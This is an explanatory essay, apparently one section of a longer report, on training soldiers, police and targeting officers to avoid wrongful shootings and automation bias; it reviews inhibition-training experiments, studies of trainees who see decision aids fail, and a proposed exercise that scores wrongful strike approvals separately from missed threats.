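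*Rules of Engagement Dilemma Training*, an older Army list of situations for peace operations, includes three with a large crowd. In one, the crowd approaches with unknown intentions, and in the other two it looks jubilant or angry. Because the size of the crowd stays the same, the trainee has to respond to its behaviour. Another situation is a person with a weapon, who in many countries could be a farmer or a guard.

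Lewis attributed the fall in civilian casualties in Afghanistan to better guidance and training together, so his review cannot show how much the training contributed. He also found that the lessons of Iraq's checkpoints had apparently not reached the troops in Afghanistan, and recommended making the new training permanent. The US Army's *Protection of Civilians* (2015) later replaced a 2012 manual on reducing civilian casualties, so the subject at least stayed in doctrine.

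These exercises are hard to score because the rule is vague. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016) examined the American standing rules of 2005, which define hostile intent as the threat of imminent force and add that imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous". A Marine lawyer told the clinic, "You know it when you see it." An instructor applying that standard has little basis for telling a trainee that a decision was wrong.

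A 2009 handbook from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law offers a clearer test, which requires both the capability and the intention to do harm. An instructor could ask trainees to write down their evidence for each. At a checkpoint, this would soon expose weak reasoning. Any car can kill, so nearly every driver has the capability, and trainees must decide based on the evidence of intention. A trainee who has written only "did not stop" would have to explain why a frightened or inattentive driver would have stopped.

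Most of this training is for soldiers who may have to fire within seconds. *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in a Large-Scale Contingency Operation Wargame* (Lewis, Olson and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise for planners. In February 2025, 25 people, mostly from the American command for the Pacific and its component forces, spent four days in Honolulu studying how to reduce civilian harm in a large war. Exercises for planners could address mistakes like the one in Minab, which entered the plan long before the missile launch.

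Training can also make people too cautious. The Lieber Institute's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* reports that trainers at an Army combat training centre routinely met commanders who restricted their own operations far more than necessary. The trainers call this a "COIN hangover", after the counterinsurgency wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. This is their impression, with no counts to support it, but an exercise that penalised only wrongful shootings would encourage such excessive restraint.

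No public exercise appears to combine ambiguous behaviour with software flags. The closest is the Australian experiment by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, but it was designed to measure the effect of software labels, not to teach trainees when to doubt them.

### Tests of whether practice reduces wrongful shooting

Much of the experimental work concerns response inhibition, the ability to stop an action already begun. In *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) had volunteers play a shooting game with armed targets and civilians. Labroots' *Training can keep cops from trigger errors* reports that 88 young adults took part, playing a commercial Nintendo Wii game. Players who did poorly on separate tests of response inhibition shot more civilians. Motor impulsivity, or an "itchy trigger finger", did not predict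 civilian casualties.

Some of the volunteers then had three one-hour sessions on two inhibition tasks, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Itchy Trigger Finger?*. They shot fewer civilians afterwards, while a comparison group that practised visual search did not improve. The Gist's *The neuroscience of (not) pulling the trigger* (2015) reports that the trained players hit more of the right targets and fewer of the wrong ones. In signal detection terms, this suggests better discrimination, not just a higher threshold for firing. Duke Today (2015) adds that the researchers did not yet know which part of the training had worked or how long the benefit would last.

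It is less clear whether the benefit carries over to real weapons. In *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues (2019) gave similar training to police officers, who fired live ammunition from their own service weapons before and after it. The researchers report significant improvements. Biggs also worked on this study, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

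An independent British trial found no such carry-over. In *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023) published their analysis plan in advance and randomly assigned 73 students to two versions of an online task. Both groups searched sets of five pictures for a person with a weapon, in six sessions of about half an hour. For the training group, half the sets also contained a conspicuous red distractor to ignore. Afterwards these students did better on a standard test of ignoring irrelevant arrows, but no better on a task in which a picture of a person appeared for half a second and they had to press a key only if the person was armed.

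This result weakens the case for inhibition training but does not refute it. A third of the students dropped out before the second round of tests, and the trial was large enough to detect only a fairly big effect. The British task may also have trained the wrong kind of inhibition, because the students practised ignoring a distraction, whereas Biggs and colleagues linked civilian casualties to failing to stop an action already under way.

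More realistic practice has produced a bigger change, but in a weaker experiment. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, 24 people faced role-players before and after force-on-force training, in which trainees fire non-lethal ammunition at live opponents. Seven shot an unarmed person before the training and none did afterwards, though all 24 still shot the attacker. There was no comparison group, so some may have learned from the first test that an aggressive person could be unarmed. The paper puts the probability of a chance result below 1 in 1,000, which looks too low because seven changes would all go the same way by chance about once in 64 times.

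Another approach teaches people where to look. In Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück (2024), *Blended police firearms training improves performance in shoot/don't shoot scenarios*, 52 police cadets learned either gaze control and attention or conventional marksmanship. The first group responded faster afterwards. Nobody in either group shot an unarmed person, even before the training, so the experiment could not show whether the training prevents wrongful shootings. Participants in an earlier live-fire study, *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, behaved more cautiously with real bullets than they usually do with training equipment, which suggests one reason such errors may be rare on a firing range.

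In most of these tests, the right answer was visible because the person either held a weapon or did not. Learning to stop before shooting a man with a phone does not teach someone to judge whether a man digging by a road means harm. Faster self-control also would not have helped the strike cell in Kabul, which watched a car for eight hours and misread what it saw.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

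Teaching people to question a machine has a better experimental basis, though the evidence comes from industrial control rooms rather than targeting cells. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey asked engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. When something broke, a software aid raised an alarm and displayed a diagnosis and a suggested repair. Students could check the diagnosis by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

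The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to check it. During training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students, and the experimenter made sure they learned of both. It worked perfectly for the other students. In a 100-minute test with 14 faults, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

| Error in the test | Students who had only had a warning | Students who had met missed faults |
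|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Did not notice the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had encountered faults that the automation missed during training were much less likely to make the first omission error. The other students learned much the same lesson from one failure during the test. The training did nothing to prevent the commission error. The percentages are rough because the analysis included only 23 students, but the contrast between the two kinds of error is large.

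In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, summarised by Bahner and colleagues, students who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only received a warning. They did not watch the system any more closely when the aid was silent. More thorough checking should reduce commission errors but may not eliminate them. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the later experiment had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

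An officer who has practised targeting with software that overlooks launchers may learn to search the unmarked parts of the map but still approve a strike on a mislabelled truck. Training meant to reduce false threats therefore has to include examples of them. Staff who expected Maven to warn them about stale intelligence would also have needed an exercise in which an entry was out of date and the software gave no warning.

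In Skitka's second simulator experiment, explaining automation bias reduced commission errors but not omissions, the opposite of the effect of showing people missed faults. Her figures also help separate the effect of the explanation from that of the order to check. Students told that they must verify every instruction followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong ones, while those who also received an explanation of the bias followed 2.59, or about 43%.

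Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey had worked on both spacecraft experiments, so he knew that training can help. The review's conclusion is consistent with those experiments if "prevented" means eliminated. Training can make these errors less common, but an armed force should still expect operators to make some.

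Exposure to failures could also make people too distrustful, as it might have done with the Australian trainees if their software had usually been right. The spacecraft experiment could not test for this because the aid missed faults about as often in training as afterwards. People should also leave some machines alone. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely. Trainees need to learn when the machine fails, which they cannot learn simply by seeing that it can fail.

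### Making people answer for their decisions

Holding people accountable costs less than running an exercise, but the results are mixed. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those students made fewer omission and commission errors on the simulated flight task. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability did not significantly help professional pilots, perhaps because pilots already answer for their passengers' lives.

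*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a study in which 52 students did a simulated combat-identification task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, except among students who were accountable for their performance. The study's summary does not separate attacks on friends from missed enemies, so accountability may have reduced one more than the other.

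An officer whose superiors ask only about launchers that escaped has a reason to approve doubtful targets, so making that officer more accountable would probably increase wrongful approvals. The Skitka result would carry over to a real unit only if superiors reviewed both missed threats and wrongful approvals, which requires someone to find out afterwards which approved targets were harmless.

### The West Point comparison

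West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as comparable civilians, and Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* attributes this to training. The academy had made "The Human and the Machine" its special academic theme for 2024–25, and the cadets' AI knowledge scores were nearly twice those of the general public, so the teaching plausibly helped.

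But nobody tested the cadets before their courses, and there was no comparison group of cadets who hadn't been taught the material. People who apply to West Point and get in may already be more careful than most, and knowledge of AI did not predict who resisted bad advice. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective", and that the cadets' education is probably not representative of the military today.

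West Point could test this teaching fairly easily. It could teach the material to a randomly chosen half of a new class in the first term and to the other half in the second, and give everyone the aircraft test between the two terms. If the first group did clearly better, that would be good evidence that the teaching works.

### An illustration of a combined exercise

The exercise below is an untested illustration. It uses the 1,000 vehicles from the earlier worked example, with 18 true flags and 98 false ones.

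A trainee sits at a screen like Maven's and reviews the 116 flags one at a time. Each flag opens a video clip and a short file. The trainee can approve a strike, reject the flag or ask for more information, but asking takes time and sometimes lets a real attacker act. The trainee has 90 seconds for each of the first 58 flags and 20 seconds for each of the rest. The trainee can also open any vehicle the software has not flagged, and two of these are hostile.

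The clips show behaviour that could mean several things. A driver may speed up because he is frightened or because he is attacking, and a man digging by the road may be clearing a drain or burying a mine. The designers fix each person's intention when they write the script, so the exercise has a known answer about intent, which real operations lack. They also base some clips on likely blind spots. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) warns that software trained to spot threats from the way people move may flag someone with a disability, and that reviewers are unlikely to notice the mistake when it matches their own assumptions. A few files contain an outdated database entry with no warning, and the trainee can discover that it is outdated only by checking a second source.

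The exercise has to score missed threats and wrongful approvals separately. A combined score hides the difference between a good reviewer and a useless one:

| Trainee | Flagged threats missed (of 18) | Harmless vehicles approved (of 98) | Flags judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 3 | 15 | 84% |
| Deferential | 1 | 69 | 40% |
| Rejects every flag | 18 | 0 | 84% |

Because most flags are false, a trainee who rejects everything without looking gets the same overall mark as a careful trainee. A third score could record how often the trainee opened the second source before approving a strike. That would help an instructor distinguish trainees who never looked from those who looked and still accepted the machine's flag.

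After each block, trainees would see every mistake of both kinds. Real operations seldom provide such balanced feedback. Instructors would also need to change the terrain and the software's error rate between sessions, or trainees might memorise one machine's faults.

A realistic base rate leaves only two unflagged threats in a session, too few to measure one trainee's omission errors reliably. Instructors would have to pool results from many trainees or run a separate block with more unflagged threats. The 98 harmless vehicles give a much more reliable measure of wrongful approvals. To test whether the exercise works, researchers could use new clips a month later to compare officers who had done it with officers who had heard a lecture. If officers' rates of wrongful approval typically differed from the average by about 15 percentage points, 36 officers in each group would give an 80 per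 cent chance of detecting a 10-point improvement.

### What policy requires

American policy requires training but does not publicly set a standard for how well people must resist a machine's errors. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems calls for training that helps operators and commanders understand what a system can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The directive is about weapons, so it is unclear how far it covers a decision-support system like Maven.

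The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, says states should train people who use military AI or approve its use to understand its limits, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding. Kahn reports that the draft text of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons also mentions automation bias, but a negotiating draft imposes no duties.

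None of these texts specifies what a trained person should be able to do, so a certificate of attendance would satisfy the wording of the declaration while showing very little about the person's ability. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users' understanding of a system. An exercise that scores wrongful approvals and missed threats separately could supply such a standard, for example by setting a maximum rate for each.

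### Volume, haste and missing data

Critics can object that training puts the burden on the operator when the causes lie elsewhere. CNA (2024) sorted the failures behind more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm into four types: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and failure to explore ways of reducing harm. The training described here mainly addresses bias and false assumptions.

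Even when training works, a higher volume of flags can cancel the benefit. Suppose training halves the share of false flags that officers approve, from 30 to 15 per cent. With 98 false flags, wrongful approvals fall from about 29 to 15. If commanders then decide that their better-trained staff can clear four times as many flags, wrongful approvals rise to about 59. Time pressure has a similar effect, because an officer with 20 seconds cannot do a two-minute check. Greater scepticism would also not have shown the Minab reviewers the analyst's 2019 note, because it never reached their database.

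Commanders can take the training too. If an exercise shows that a unit's wrongful approvals double when the time per flag drops from 90 seconds to 20, the commander has evidence for accepting fewer targets. Before the 2003 war, Patriot crews practised drills that rewarded speed, and nobody could have learned from those drills when crews were deciding too quickly.

Training can also teach people to treat missing information as a reason to wait. Trainees can practise asking for a second source before approving a strike on an old database entry, as someone should have done with the Minab file. This helps only if officers' units let them ask and give them someone to call.

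Kahn thinks armed forces could manage these risks better than companies do, because they control how they test systems, write procedures and train users. But that control makes it tempting to train officers instead of making more expensive changes, such as replacing a target database from the 1980s. Training also makes it easier to say, after a mistaken strike, that the officer had been warned.
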